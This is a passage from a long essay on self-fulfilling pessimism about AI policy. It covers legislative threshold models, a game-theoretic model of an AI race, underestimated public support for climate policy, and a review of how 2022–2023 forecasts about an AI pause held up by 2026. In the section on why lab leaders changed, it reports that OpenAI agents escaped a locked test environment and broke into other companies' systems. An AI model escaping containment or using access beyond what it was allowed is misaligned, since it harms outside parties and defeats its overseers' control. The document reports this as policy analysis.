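| 10 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 40 | 10 | No | No |
| 60 | 70 | No | Yes |
| 70 | 70 | Yes | Yes |

The members have the same opinions in every row. A commentator who predicts 10 backers will be exactly right and have helped defeat the bill.

Suppose instead that 10 members back the bill regardless, 30 back it if they expect at least 50 backers, and 60 never will. Even if everyone believes a forecast of 70, only 40 will vote for the bill. A forecast of 10 is the only one that would come true. The bill would fail even if nobody published a forecast, so a campaigner who accused the commentator of defeatism would be mistaken.

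A reporter who counted public supporters before the vote might find ten in each legislature. To tell the legislatures apart, she would have to ask each member privately, "Would you vote for this bill if you were sure that it would pass?" Seventy would say yes in one legislature and 40 in the other. Members may not answer honestly, but she would still learn far more than by asking whether they support the bill today.

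Pessimists also have an easier job than optimists in the first legislature. The bill passes only if 41 of the 60 undecided members believe it will have enough backers, so a pessimist needs only 20 of them to doubt it. When a bill needs a broad coalition, a fairly small group of doubters can make a forecast of failure come true.

Real politicians would not all have the same threshold. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot only after a certain number of others have started. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. But if the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would riot alone, because nobody would be willing to be second. The two crowds differ in only one person's threshold, but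 a newspaper would describe the first as a mob and the second as a peaceful gathering with one troublemaker.

Political observers can make the same mistake. If only two senators endorse a pause, the others may be strongly against it or may be waiting for a third. If a third endorses it and no one follows, that suggests the support isn't there, but the remaining senators might all be waiting for a tenth endorsement.

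Computer scientists study similar effects in machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges applicants it predicts are risky a high interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. If it keeps updating its model with the results, it may settle on one that best fits the data its own lending produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *stable*, and show that a different model might still have predicted better if the bank had acted on that one instead.

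Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because the data that result from such predictions never contradict them. They also point out that a forecaster can predict well either by learning what people will do or by steering people towards the prediction. A commentator who says every year that Congress will not regulate AI may have a perfect record for either reason. We cannot tell which from her record, because it covers only years when legislators had heard and perhaps believed her forecast. To find out whether she has been steering them, we would need a year in which many of them expected regulation to pass.

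### Carlsmith's model of an AI race

People often compare the race to build advanced AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks this comparison may make the problem look harder than it is. He imagines that your country and a rival could each rush to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival does, the chance is 60%, because you trust your country's safety work more than the rival's. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%.

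What each country should do depends on how much it values the outcomes in which humanity survives. Carlsmith doesn't give numbers for this, so suppose that your country values a world order under its own leadership at 1, one under the rival's leadership at 0.4, a mixed order at 0.7 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first, and that the rival sees the situation as a mirror image. The expected values for your country are then:

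| | The rival waits | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| **You rush** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.33 |

A country does better to wait if its rival will wait (0.63 against 0.50) and to rush if its rival will rush (0.33 against 0.16). So there are two stable outcomes, one where both countries wait and one where both rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating but can each catch a hare alone.

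Carlsmith writes that "prophecies here can be self-fulfilling", as in this example. Let *q* be the probability that the rival waits. Waiting is better for you if 0.63*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*) is greater than 0.50*q* + 0.33(1 − *q*), so *q* must be above about 57%. If an adviser persuades your president that *q* is only 40%, your country will rush. The rival will see this and rush too, and the adviser will appear to have been right.

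A small change in values removes this effect. Suppose that each country values its own leadership at 1, a mixed order at 0.5, and the rival's leadership at 0, as if living under the rival were no better than extinction. If the rival waits, a country gets 0.45 by waiting and 0.50 by rushing. If the rival rushes, it gets 0 by waiting and 0.25 by rushing. Each country rushes whatever it expects the other to do, so this version is a prisoner's dilemma. Both end up with 0.25 when they could have had 0.45, but a forecast that the rival will rush doesn't cause this outcome, because both would have rushed without it.

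Whether pessimism about a treaty is self-fulfilling depends partly on how bad each government thinks the other's leadership would be. An American official who regards a Chinese-led world as hardly better than extinction will not be persuaded to support a treaty by a forecast that China is willing to wait. That official will need to know that China could not win by cheating.

Inspections could help. Suppose they would reveal a secret project early enough for a waiting country to start late and still have a one-in-four chance of finishing first. Under the harsher values, rushing while the rival waits is now worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, which is less than the 0.45 from waiting. Rushing is still the better reply to a rival that rushes, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Under the original values, the same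 inspections would mean that each side needs to be only about 28% confident that the other will wait before it waits too, down from 57%. Technical work on verification therefore supports diplomatic work on trust, because better inspections reduce how much trust each government needs.

Carlsmith adds that in some situations both sides should wait, whatever each expects the other to do. This could happen if two rushed projects were more dangerous than one. In the example with the original values, suppose that the risk of extinction is 80% if both rush. Rushing alongside the rival is then worth 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, while letting the rival rush alone is worth 0.16. A government that understood this would wait even if it was sure that the rival would rush, so a pessimistic forecast would not start a race.

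One side may also not believe in the danger. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 2% whether or not either side slows down will rush regardless of what its rival does, and would not want a joint slowdown. Forecasters who say so are describing it accurately. Reassuring it about the rival's intentions would not change its decision, but evidence about the risk might.

The model has only two players, who choose once between waiting and rushing, but real governments choose repeatedly and can see some of what others do. A government that isn't confident enough to stop could limit its largest training runs for six months and watch how the other responds. It would risk much less than by stopping entirely while the other rushed, and it would get evidence about *q* that no forecaster could provide.

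### Do people misjudge how popular a policy is?

If many people are waiting for others to support a policy, it matters whether they correctly estimate how many others support it. The best evidence on this is about climate policy, where people consistently underestimate support.

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 Americans what share of the country supported several climate policies. They compared the answers with national polls that described the policies in the same words. In the polls, 67% of Americans supported a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies with the money returned through tax breaks, but the average guess was 37%. For building renewable energy projects on public land, the figures were 80% and 43%. Across the questions, between 79% and 88% of participants guessed too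 low. Democrats, independents and Republicans all underestimated support, and people were no better at judging their own state than the whole country. Psychologists call such a widely shared mistake about what other people think *pluralistic ignorance*.

The way people guess may explain part of the gap. Many answers were close to 50% or 25%, so some participants probably picked a convenient number. Someone with no idea would tend to choose a number near the middle, which is too low for any policy that most people support. But the averages were well below 50%, so uncertainty alone cannot explain them.

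*Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) examines whether people misjudge public opinion because they mostly know people like themselves. This could explain why opponents of climate policy underestimate support for it, but supporters should then overestimate it. Sparkman and colleagues found that Democrats underestimate it too, so people's social circles cannot be the whole explanation. They also found larger errors among people who lived in more conservative areas or followed conservative news, but these are only correlations, and people may choose news that suits what they already believe.

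Americans are not unusual in this. For *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Our World in Data reports that participants' estimates of how many of their compatriots would say yes averaged 43% across countries and were too low in every country.

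People who say they would give 1% of their income might not actually do it, so the gap between the 69% who said they would and the 43% that participants guessed is not necessarily all error. The participants may have predicted their neighbours' behaviour better than the 69% figure suggests. Andre and colleagues' other main finding does not depend on whether people would give as much as they say. They report that people are more willing to contribute if they expect others to, which makes them like the 60 undecided legislators. A population like this can get stuck doing little if its members are too pessimistic about one another.

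Politicians make similar mistakes. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) surveyed American state politicians and found that politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and two colleagues (2019) found that senior congressional staff misjudged the opinions of the people their members represent. The errors were larger among staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information.

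Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for AI regulation. Pollsters have asked what people think about AI but not what they believe others think. A 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, for example, found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. To look for pluralistic ignorance, researchers could ask a second sample and a group of congressional staff to guess these figures. They should do the same for a joint halt with China, because people can oppose a nearby data center without wanting AI development to stop.

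People could misjudge support for AI rules in either direction. Staff who meet mostly with technology companies might underestimate support for strict rules, as staff did with climate policy. Pause campaigners who spend their time with one another might greatly overestimate it. If people guess correctly, a senator who expects little support for a pause would be right, and campaigners would have to change people's opinions rather than correct mistaken beliefs about what others think.

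Correcting legislators' mistakes about public opinion can change how they vote. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about spending proposals before the state legislature. They sent the results for each district to a randomly chosen half of the legislators, who were then much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. This is strong evidence because the experiment was randomized and measured real votes. But the result may not carry over from state spending to a pause in AI development, where a senator would also be thinking about donors, colleagues and China.

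Broad support for a policy can also be weak. Someone may tell a pollster that she favours an AI treaty but never vote on that basis, while an opponent whose job depends on AI may vote almost entirely on that issue. So a legislator who ignores the poll may still understand her voters well.

### Three conditions

A pessimistic forecast makes itself true only when the people who hear it believe it, can affect the outcome, and base their choices on what they expect others to do.

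Many forecasts never reach anyone who can affect the outcome. If a group of students in Ohio agrees that China will never sign a treaty, that won't change China's decision. A forecast about technology, such as one that inspectors won't be able to detect small training runs by 2028, doesn't itself change what chips or sensors can do, but it can matter if it reaches the officials who decide whether to pay for better sensors.

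Whether a forecast makes itself true also depends on how the people who hear it respond. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do *trackers* and people who do the opposite *hermits*. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Drivers choosing a route are hermits, since a forecast that a road will be empty can fill it with cars. Some people cooperate or refuse whatever others do. Pessimism is self-fulfilling among trackers and self-defeating among hermits, and it has no effect on the rest.

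Forecasts about a pause may be partly self-defeating, because volunteers may stay at home if they hear that the campaign is certain to win and work harder if they hear that it is losing. Merton called a forecast that prevents its own fulfilment a "suicidal prophecy". Forecasters sometimes hope for this. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (a 2026 review of research on predictions that influence their targets) gives the example of predicting that a patient will fall ill in order to prevent the illness. Similarly, a scientist who says that companies will go on building dangerous systems unless Congress acts would be glad to be wrong.

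Polls can move voters towards the leading party or towards the party that is behind. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, call these the bandwagon and underdog effects, and trace the first to mental shortcuts and the second to concerns about fairness. Anyone who claims that pessimism about an AI pause is self-fulfilling should therefore say which effect is stronger among the people in question.

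Finally, the audience must believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera finds that when nearly everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is whether people find the forecaster credible. An investor in AI companies who says that regulation is hopeless may convince fewer senators than a respected former colleague who says so with regret. A forecast also has little effect if it repeats what everyone already expects. If everyone in Washington thinks a pause won't happen, one more newspaper column saying so changes nothing, even if that shared expectation is what prevents the pause. In that case any blame is spread over hundreds of people, none of whom could have changed the result by keeping quiet.

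The table shows how the conditions apply to forecasts that people might make about AI policy.

| Forecast | Audience | Could it make itself true? |
|---|---|---|
| "The Senate will never pass an audit law" | Senators who like the law but fear being alone | Yes |
| "China will race whatever we do" | American officials who would wait if China did | Yes, if their own racing then makes China race |
| "China will race whatever we do" | American officials who would race anyway | No, it has no effect on their choice |
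| "No inspector will ever find a hidden data center" | Governments deciding whether to fund research | Only if the research would have worked |
| "Congress is certain to ban large training runs" | AI companies with large lobbying budgets | It may defeat itself |

### How expectations change

Merton thought that people could escape a self-fulfilling prophecy only by giving up the belief that started it, but he doubted that information campaigns alone would persuade them to. His main example was American labour unions whose white members kept Black workers out because they believed that Black workers would break strikes. Exclusion left many Black workers with few jobs open to them except those of men on strike, which seemed to confirm the belief. In industries where unions admitted Black workers, strikebreaking by them almost disappeared. The example suggests that changing the rules can sometimes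 do more than argument to change a belief, because it lets people see how others behave under different conditions.

A legislature could do something similar with a conditional pledge. Each willing member confidentially signs a promise to vote for the bill if at least 50 members sign, and a clerk reveals the names only if 50 do. In the legislature with 60 undecided members, 70 would sign and the bill would pass, whatever the newspapers had predicted. In the legislature where 60 members are firmly opposed, only 40 would sign, their names would stay secret, and the sponsors would know that the pessimists had been right about the votes.

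Governments can make the same kind of promise that Anthropic made when it said it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so. Such promises work best when each side would wait if the other did. If the governments' preferences create a prisoner's dilemma, both could sign in good faith and still be tempted to break their word, so they would need the inspections before they could rely much on each other's promises.

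## How have forecasts about AI policy held up since 2023?

In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts listed the reasons that people concerned about AI had given her for not trying to slow it. Their pessimism about governments has mostly held up, but their pessimism about persuading people has proved much less accurate.

### The pessimism of 2022

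*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) recorded several forecasts. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected a backlash in which AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. Others told Grace that it was practically impossible to convince even AI professors of the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on extinction risk from AI, thought that persuading the most careful laboratories would achieve very little. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he wrote, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

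Grace replied that people often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Many countries have avoided cloning humans without any explicit agreement to do so. These examples show that people sometimes turn down profitable technologies. They are weaker evidence about AI, because neither cloning nor a vaccine would have given a government military superiority. Several states raced to build nuclear weapons, which did offer that advantage, before treaties limited their spread.

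Grace also doubted that AI was an arms race. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which both lose 10 units instead. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so it is better than neither player building only if *p* is below 45%. If the other player is going to build anyway, building is better as long as *p* is below 90%. Grace sets *p* at 50%, so each player should do whatever the other does.

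The numbers are invented, as Grace says, and 10 units is a very small loss to assign to extinction. If disaster meant a loss of 100 units, building alone would beat a joint halt only if *p* were below about 8%, while the 90% threshold would stay the same. In surveys from that time, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10%. Someone with that belief and those values could reasonably say "I will stop if the others do" and keep building in the meantime.

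Grace thought public opinion could move fast, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread, and that ordinary people would be easier to convince than intellectuals who had already argued about the subject online. She also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would bring "a decent slow-down", though she admitted she had little evidence.

### What followed the 2023 letter

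An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Bill Gates said he did not understand who could stop, or whether every country would agree to stop. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, wrote that only government intervention could realistically make every team stop, and that such intervention would be terrible innovation policy.

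The forecast that no pause would follow was right. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next, more capable model. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing existing plans and thought the letter lacked technical detail. Ng's claim about what governments could do remains untested because no government tried to stop every team.

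The leading countries have gone three and three-quarter years without a joint pause, which is evidence against forecasts that one was likely. If a pause had a 30% chance of starting each year, the chance of getting this far without one was about 26%. But we can't tell from this how unlikely a pause was. Someone who gave it a 5% chance each year would have put the chance of this outcome at 83%, and someone who gave it 0.5% would have put it at 98%. A reader who initially found those two forecasts equally plausible should now favour the lower one by only 54 to 46.

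Until 2023, many of the people who most feared AI had not asked for a slowdown. Grace described something close to a taboo on the subject. The failure of AI regulation before then is therefore weak evidence about what a serious campaign could have achieved.

The forecast that nobody could convince AI professors of the risk from AI failed within six months of Grace's essay. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's most cited computer scientists, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman and Amodei signed it too. Signing required little of them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped building AI, but the forecast was only about whether professors could be convinced.

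### One campaigner's memory

In *Overton window shift amnesia* (June 2026), Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, recalled AI safety experts in Berkeley telling her in 2023 that a pause was "all but impossible", technically and politically. They said that extinction was too strange a subject for a mass movement, that politicians would avoid it, and that public support for a pause was shallow. Elmore thinks people forget such judgments once opinion shifts because they assume they always held the view that is now respectable.

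Elmore names none of the experts and has an obvious interest in remembering them as wrong. But Grace's essay, written before the dispute, confirms that people in the same circles talked this way about slowing AI. It does not confirm the wording or the claim that nearly everyone agreed.

Elmore's evidence of change is mixed. She cites Mitt Romney, the former senator and presidential candidate, who she says called extinction risk from AI the country's most urgent priority. Romney introduced a bill on catastrophic AI risks in December 2024, weeks before he left the Senate, but Congress did not pass it. The experts were wrong that no prominent politician would take up the subject, but they correctly expected little to result from it in those years.

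She also cites David Sacks, President Trump's former AI "czar". Sacks had shared an article arguing that AI companies should stop at once if their leaders' warnings were true, and added "Yes". This is weak evidence that he had moved towards a pause, since someone who thinks the warnings are false could also agree with that argument. In September, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

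### What the public thought

Byrnes expected voters to resist limits on research, but polls found majority support for a pause. In April 2023, 69% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The research group Rethink Priorities worded its question differently that spring and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Because the two polls asked different questions, the gap between 69% and 51% is not good evidence of a trend.

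The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked people whether they feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came in the months after ChatGPT's release, which supports Grace's view that opinion can move quickly. Concern then barely changed for two years while the models improved greatly.

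The experts Elmore remembers made a subtler forecast, that people would tell pollsters they supported a pause but would not vote on it. Elmore says Americans now rank the danger of AI above abortion and guns, but she doesn't name the poll. Testing the forecast would require asking voters about the same list of issues in 2023 and 2026. The November 2026 midterm elections are also ambiguous evidence. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes an expert who thought voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI", whereas Krueger argued that the elections were not really about data centers.

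By July 2026, the idea of a moratorium on data centers was "going mainstream" among Democrats, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. In March, moderate Democrats had rejected the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill within hours.

### How the laboratory leaders' positions changed

In January 2026 Amodei still criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024, much of which he compared to religion or science fiction, but he also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 4 June his company argued for a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier development so that society and safety research could keep up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as the first explicit call by a leading laboratory for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

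On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Within days Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down in case it became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

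Byrnes's forecast is the clearest failure among those of 2022. He had predicted that AI researchers would treat advocates of restraint as enemies, but more than a thousand researchers were now asking for a way to restrain their own industry. Hostility came instead from the president's supporters. By September, Amodei had become what Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called "a MAGA bogeyman".

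Amodei went further in September, when he proposed that companies give evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek cooperation with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. On 30 November he added the outline of a law, and Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before each step up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

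So the leaders had not adopted the position of the 2023 letter. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and Altman wants a ceiling that rises. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks answered the September proposals by telling the companies to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return. He would rather discipline companies through product liability, meaning lawsuits over harm, than through government approval of models.

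Grace's guess about ten leaders can now be partly checked. Several of the most important leaders say they are convinced, and the result by December 2026 was a few short delays. Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI paused its training for a time after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July. Few people would call this a decent slowdown. Grace's defenders could reply that fewer than ten leaders are convinced, or that some are less convinced than they claim.

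### What governments required

No government has passed a law that halts AI development or limits how capable a model may be. President Biden's order of October 2023, the strictest early American rule, made companies report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. California and New York passed transparency laws for large developers in 2025. Stanton described legislation in Congress as "largely stalled" by the end of November 2026, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill had not become law.

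The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It commits governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not include the limits on training that pause campaigners want. The United States and China have no agreement to slow down AI development. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei praises a smaller step they have taken, towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

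The hotline fits an argument by Muhammad Amir, a researcher on international security. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues that rivalry makes even a conditional pause unworkable, because each side must give up an advantage without knowing whether the other has done the same. He expects crisis channels to do better because each government benefits from having one whatever its rival does. The hotline is only one success for his forecast, and governments have not yet tried a conditional pause.

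On 12 June 2026, with almost no warning, the Commerce Department took the most forceful government action of the period, ordering Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline and objected that the order did not specify the national security concerns, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order for the government to vet advanced models before release, but participation was voluntary. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

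The order stopped people from using two finished models for 18 days but left Anthropic free to train the next one. Elmore, writing the day after the restrictions began, called them "a partial pause in one swoop", but a pause would have stopped development. The episode still refutes the view that the American government would never interfere with a leading model, or could do so only after years of legislation. It also gives some support to the worry about evasion, since Anthropic noted that people could reproduce the flagged weakness in rival companies' systems.

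By the autumn the White House had returned to voluntary measures. On 29 September six companies signed an accord that Trump described as "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The table sets the main forecasts beside the record.

| Forecast | When | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to slow AI by regulation will fail (Byrnes) | By 2022 | Right so far |
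| Such attempts will turn AI researchers against safety advocates (Byrnes) | By 2022 | Mostly wrong |
| Nobody can convince AI professors of the danger (reported by Grace) | By 2022 | Wrong within months |
| Convincing ten laboratory leaders will bring a decent slowdown (Grace) | 2022 | Not so far |
| No six-month pause will follow the letter (many critics) | 2023 | Right |
| Extinction is too strange a subject for politicians (recalled by Elmore) | About 2023 | Wrong about some politicians, but no law limits training |

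### What became of promises to stop

A conditional pause looked like the realistic alternative in 2023, because companies could promise one without waiting for a law. That September, Anthropic committed to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. In December, OpenAI adopted a rule against further developing any model that remained at its highest risk level after safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including China, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

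The promises had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model would help someone make a biological weapon, so it applied the stronger protections its policy required before releasing the model. Such a policy should lead to better safeguards rather than a halt, as long as the safeguards are ready in time.

However, companies also loosened the terms. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if its rivals did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would help nobody. Anthropic now expects to slow down if other leading developers verifiably do so.

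A legislator who forecast in 2023 that such promises would weaken once competition grew fiercer would have been right, but wrong to conclude that companies would never delay anything. Anthropic's six-week postponement came nine months after it had dropped the promise. Amodei said the postponement was a precaution and not a response to any particular incident, and the company alone chose its date and length.

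### Why did the leaders change?

The simplest explanation is that models have become stronger, and it fits Amodei's case best. In 2023 he thought models were too weak for a pause to be useful. In April 2026 one of Anthropic's models found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and by June the company's models were writing more than 80% of its code. Amodei could apply the same reasoning to these stronger models and reach a different answer.

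Incidents seem to matter more for Altman. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The employees' letter appeared a week later, and the break-ins may have led more people to sign it. But they cannot have started the shift, because Anthropic had called for the option of a pause almost seven weeks before the disclosure.

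Advocates had been making the case for years. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a letter on superintelligence, which Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described as a call for a moratorium. But company leaders did not move in 2023, when the pause letter was front-page news, which suggests that such campaigns were not enough on their own. Campaigners may still have supplied the ideas that leaders turned to when the models alarmed them, which would fit Kingdon's account of policy windows. There is no way to test what would have happened in 2026 without the earlier campaigns.

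Commercial interest could also explain much of what the leaders said, since a company that is ahead may gain from a limit on the pace of development that applies to all companies. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $2 trillion, and its leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But self-interest doesn't explain the timing well, because companies had much the same incentives in 2023, when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. It also doesn't easily explain why more than a thousand employees, many with valuable shares, would sign a letter that might slow their own companies. About 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, so a serious slowdown could cost these employees a lot of money.

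Sacks's challenge is a partial test of a company's sincerity. A company that slows down alone gives something up, so its sincerity is easier to believe than that of a company that waits for the others. Anthropic's six weeks are some evidence of sincerity, but the company probably gave up little compared with the value of staying near the front. Failing the test would not prove a company insincere, because in Grace's game a player who fears disaster but expects the rival to build should build too, and will look from outside like a player who doesn't care.

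### Forecasts that are still open

In the summer of 2026, Leicht told ChinaTalk that he would not be surprised if the midterms were fairly quiet on AI, because many politicians were still avoiding the issue. He expected them to study the results and decide they could not face another election without having acted, which would lead to serious legislation in 2027. The campaign was probably louder on AI than he expected. His more important forecast, about legislation, remains open because the new Congress, with Democrats in control of both houses, does not begin until January.

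Amodei's draft principles are one candidate for such a law, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for them outside Anthropic. The White House may also dislike whatever Democrats pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Leicht predicted that politicians of both parties would feel they had to act, and that could come true even in a year when no AI bill becomes law.

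## Should advocates say what they want or what they expect to get?

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, advocates of AI safety may get half an hour with each legislator who agrees to see them. Some would like every leading country to halt AI development but expect an audit law at best. They have to decide which to talk about. People who agree about the danger have argued over this choice since 2023.

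### The accusation of lying

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) describes how safety researchers, investors and politicians explained their guarded public statements. They reasoned that stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence would be great but is infeasible, so they promoted something feasible instead. Because officials might ignore anyone who asks for too much, they also hid their larger wish, while taking care not to say anything outright false.

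This reasoning combines claims about desirability, feasibility and the speaker's credibility, any of which could be wrong. Leahy and Alfour mainly dispute the conclusion. They argue that hiding beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others is lying, whatever the intention.

Their other complaint is about coordination. When they called for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed and was content for companies to continue under conditional pauses. They thought many supporters of conditional pauses privately wanted a halt, and that each person who said so would make it easier for the next. They admit that the first people to speak up would face personal consequences.

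This argument depends on how many people held that private view, which nobody had counted. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, replied under the post that many of the accused thought other measures could bring the risk of catastrophe below 10%. He added that a useful halt is hard to describe briefly. Stopping large training runs while chip factories kept working might achieve little, so an honest request would be closer to asking Nvidia and its suppliers to mostly shut down. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that people would start treating real disagreement as secret dishonesty.

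Leahy and Alfour had called Paul Christiano's silence the most conspicuous, because his organisation had helped to design the conditional pauses. The same day, Christiano published a statement he had written the week before. He wrote that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause could reduce the risk significantly if the world were united behind that aim, but that a pause on large training runs in the West alone might do good or harm. He denied ever hiding these views. Leahy and Alfour were right that a leading supporter of conditional pauses saw great value in a full one, but this doesn't show that he had been lying.

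### Soares's evidence that plain speech works

Leahy and Alfour present candour as a duty that has disadvantages at first. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that candour is also more persuasive. He thinks listeners notice when speakers are ashamed of a belief and take that belief less seriously. He also suspects that many advocates mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that others would react badly.

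At one dinner, Soares urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest remark anyone made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that superintelligence might wipe everyone out and that this could begin within three years.

Soares also cites the response to the book before it was published. Of the seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. People they reached through distant acquaintances also responded well, including the economist Ben Bernanke. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not endorse it publicly.

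This is reasonable evidence that some serious people will listen to a blunt warning. It is much weaker evidence that bluntness works better than restraint, because nobody sent similar people a mildly worded book. People can also praise a book about a danger without supporting the authors' remedy. The editor who featured the post on the forum LessWrong found its argument only moderately convincing, since the book's authors had presumably worked hard to get strong endorsements.

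The dispute over California's SB 1047 is harder to settle. Soares had advised its drafters to say plainly that AI threatened extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares points instead to politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who spoke of AI regulation as a threat to competition. He thinks they missed the concern about extinction because the bill looked too weak to have come from people who feared it. He describes the bill as more or less a duty to file annual safety reports, but it also included shutdown and liability rules. He concedes that he and the drafter each found support for what they already believed.

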